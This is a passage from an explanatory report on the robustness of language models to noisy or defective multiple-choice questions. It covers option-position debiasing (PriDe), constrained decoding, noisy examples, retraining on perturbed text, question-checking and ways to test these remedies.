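1. Ask a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, in all four rotations.
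2. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over the rotations. Every option has stood beside every letter once, so the options contribute equally to all four averages and only the preference differs.
3. Convert the averages into four probabilities that add up to 1, and average these over the sample.
4. Ask each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by the preference for that letter, and choose the largest result.

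Suppose the sample gives preferences of 0.40 for A, 0.25 for B, 0.20 for C and 0.15 for D. On a new question, the model gives 0.46 for A, 0.08 for B, 0.06 for C and 0.40 for D, so it would choose A. Dividing each score by the corresponding preference gives 1.15, 0.32, 0.30 and 2.67, which changes the answer to D. With a 5% sample, the method takes 1.15 calls per question, compared with four for full rotation.

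Across 20 models, PriDe reduced bias toward particular answer letters more than rotating the options did with the same amount of computation, especially when that amount was small. Accuracy usually rose slightly too. Most of the answers that changed were low-confidence ones.

Zheng and colleagues found that asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to be unbiased didn't make its accuracy depend less on the letter of the right answer. On MMLU, the standard deviation of accuracy across letters was 5.5 points, and it rose to 6.1 when they told the model that the options were shuffled and that it should consider them without bias. Written reasoning lowered it to 4.5. Removing the letters and having the model write out its chosen option lowered it to 1.0, with almost no loss of accuracy. For open models, which they scored by the probability of each option's text, removing the letters usually lowered accuracy.

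PriDe treats the preference as the same for every question. Estimates from one subject worked fairly well in others, but accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different. The method is also awkward to use when a chatbot's probabilities aren't available. Zheng and colleagues had to sample 100 answers to estimate them for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Current chatbots show little overall position bias in English, so PriDe would help them less.

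### Restricting the reply to the option letters

In *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply a remedy while the model produces its answer. Their method subtracts a penalty from the probability of every token that isn't on an approved list, adds up the scores over the steps of the reply and picks the highest total. No probability exceeds 1, so a penalty of 1 rules out every token not on the list. If the reply is one token long, this amounts to log-likelihood scoring.

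The noise in this study was irregular spacing, such as an extra space after "Answer:". The last column is for the penalty combined with a prompt that lists the possible answers.

| Model and exam | Clean | With noise | Noise, with both fixes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B, CommonsenseQA | 62.1% | 34.3% | 56.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B, CommonsenseQA | 43.0% | 0% | Over 40% |
| Gemma 3 1B, MMLU | Not given in the text | 0% | 39.0% |

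Random guessing would score 20% on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, so Gemma's score of 0% means that the scorer was not finding answer letters in the model's replies. The 39-point gain on MMLU comes mostly from fixing the answer format, not from improving the model's understanding. A better scorer might have produced much of the same gain.

The best penalty also depended on the model. Llama 3.2 1B did best at about 0.4, while Gemma improved most at 1.0. A strict list also prevents the model from writing that no option is right, so it should not be the only way of answering if some questions may be defective.

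### Putting noise in the examples or the training

A prompt can include worked examples with the same kind of noise as the question. Zheng and Saparov (2023), in *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust*, gave models eight worked examples and varied how many were perturbed. On school arithmetic, perturbing all eight raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by an average of 3.5 points when the questions had synonyms, repeated sentences or an added intermediate result. It didn't help with typos, perhaps because typos are already common in the text models learn from. Liu and colleagues, who built MulTypo, likewise found that more examples didn't make models more robust to typos.

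Examples that contain noise still need to be correct. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023), a model had to work out a rule from eight examples, and corrupting the contents of one substantially lowered its accuracy. Telling the model that some examples might be noisy only partly helped.

Training on perturbed text changes the model itself. In *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026) tested models on questions about Wikipedia passages after replacing each passage with a revised version from its edit history. Retraining on perturbed text helped encoder-only models, an older type that reads text but doesn't write it. Examples with edited passages helped large language models, but the researchers describe a general defence as an open problem.

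An earlier version of the work, *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), gives scores before and after retraining:

| Model | Original passages | Edited passages | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT | 64.5% to 57.3% | 41.0% to 43.6% | 23.5 to 13.7 points |
| RoBERTa large | 86.8% to 83.3% | 73.9% to 70.9% | 12.8 to 12.4 points |
| DeBERTa large | 88.5% to 88.0% | 73.5% to 76.9% | 15.0 to 11.1 points |

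The gap between DistilBERT's scores on the original and edited passages shrank by almost 10 points, but over 7 of those points came from doing worse on the originals. RoBERTa's gap also shrank slightly, but its scores fell on both versions. Only DeBERTa improved much on the edited passages without losing much on the originals. Even that gain may be partly luck, because the researchers had picked test questions that models of this type got wrong after the edits, and any retraining might correct some of those answers.

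A model trained only on changes that don't affect the answer might learn to ignore changes that do, such as 40 apples becoming 400. To avoid this, Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, had people change yes/no questions in ways that often changed the answer too. Models trained on these questions were 9% more robust and did as well as before on the original exam, if a changed question cost less than 60% as much to write as a new one.

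Ordinary training data may also affect how sensitive a model is to faulty input. Zhang and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, that had continued training on different data. Question-and-answer data and a mix of maths and code both raised its MMLU score from 25% to between 43% and 45%. Worst-tail degradation was 20.0 points after training on the question-and-answer data and 16.1 after the maths and code. This is one comparison on one model, so it is only weak evidence about which data to use.

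### Asking the model to check the question

Correction, voting and restricted replies can all hide a defective question. For such questions, it is better to ask the model to check the question before answering. This greatly raised detection on PCBench, but the method also produces false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues had the three models check the 1,690 exam questions for ambiguity and told them to flag only clear problems. On average, each model flagged about 21% of the questions. At least one model flagged 42%, while all three flagged only 5%. No expert checked these flags, so the number of false alarms is unknown. But the models agreed so rarely that a flag from one model is weak evidence of a fault.

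Requiring two models to agree would have reduced the flagged share to 17%, but it would miss faults that only one model detected. If the chatbot adds a warning to its answer instead of refusing, a false alarm only gives the user an extra sentence to read.

### Choosing a remedy and confirming that it works

The remedy should match the disturbance:

| Disturbance | What to try | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
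| Misspellings | Correct the spelling and keep the original | A changed number or technical term |
| Missing words | Ask the user what they meant | Extra effort for the user |
| Option order | Rotate and vote, or use PriDe if probabilities are available | Voting can strengthen a wrong answer |
| Irrelevant text | Low reasoning effort | Some large losses remain |
| Stray spaces and unreadable replies | Improve the scorer or restrict the reply | The model can't report a defect |
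| Contradictions or no correct option | Ask for a check and allow a comment | False alarms |

To confirm a gain, the tester needs questions and kinds of perturbation that weren't used to choose the remedy. For example, they could tune a spelling prompt on keyboard errors, then test it on merged words and words that sound alike. The penalty for restricted replies should come from one exam and the final score from another. Gains often don't carry over to new conditions. *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports such a failure for the training method named in its title.

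The tester should run the chatbot with and without the remedy on the same questions, both original and perturbed, and report all four scores. A useful remedy raises the score on the perturbed questions without lowering the score on the originals by much. The test set should also include defective questions, to show whether the remedy hides their faults.

Detecting small gains requires very large tests. Romanou and colleagues used 247,612 answers to show that written reasoning reduced Claude's drop by 0.4 points, which was more than chance would explain. With a few hundred questions, a tester could detect a large effect, such as that of repairing unreadable replies, but not a 0.4-point one.
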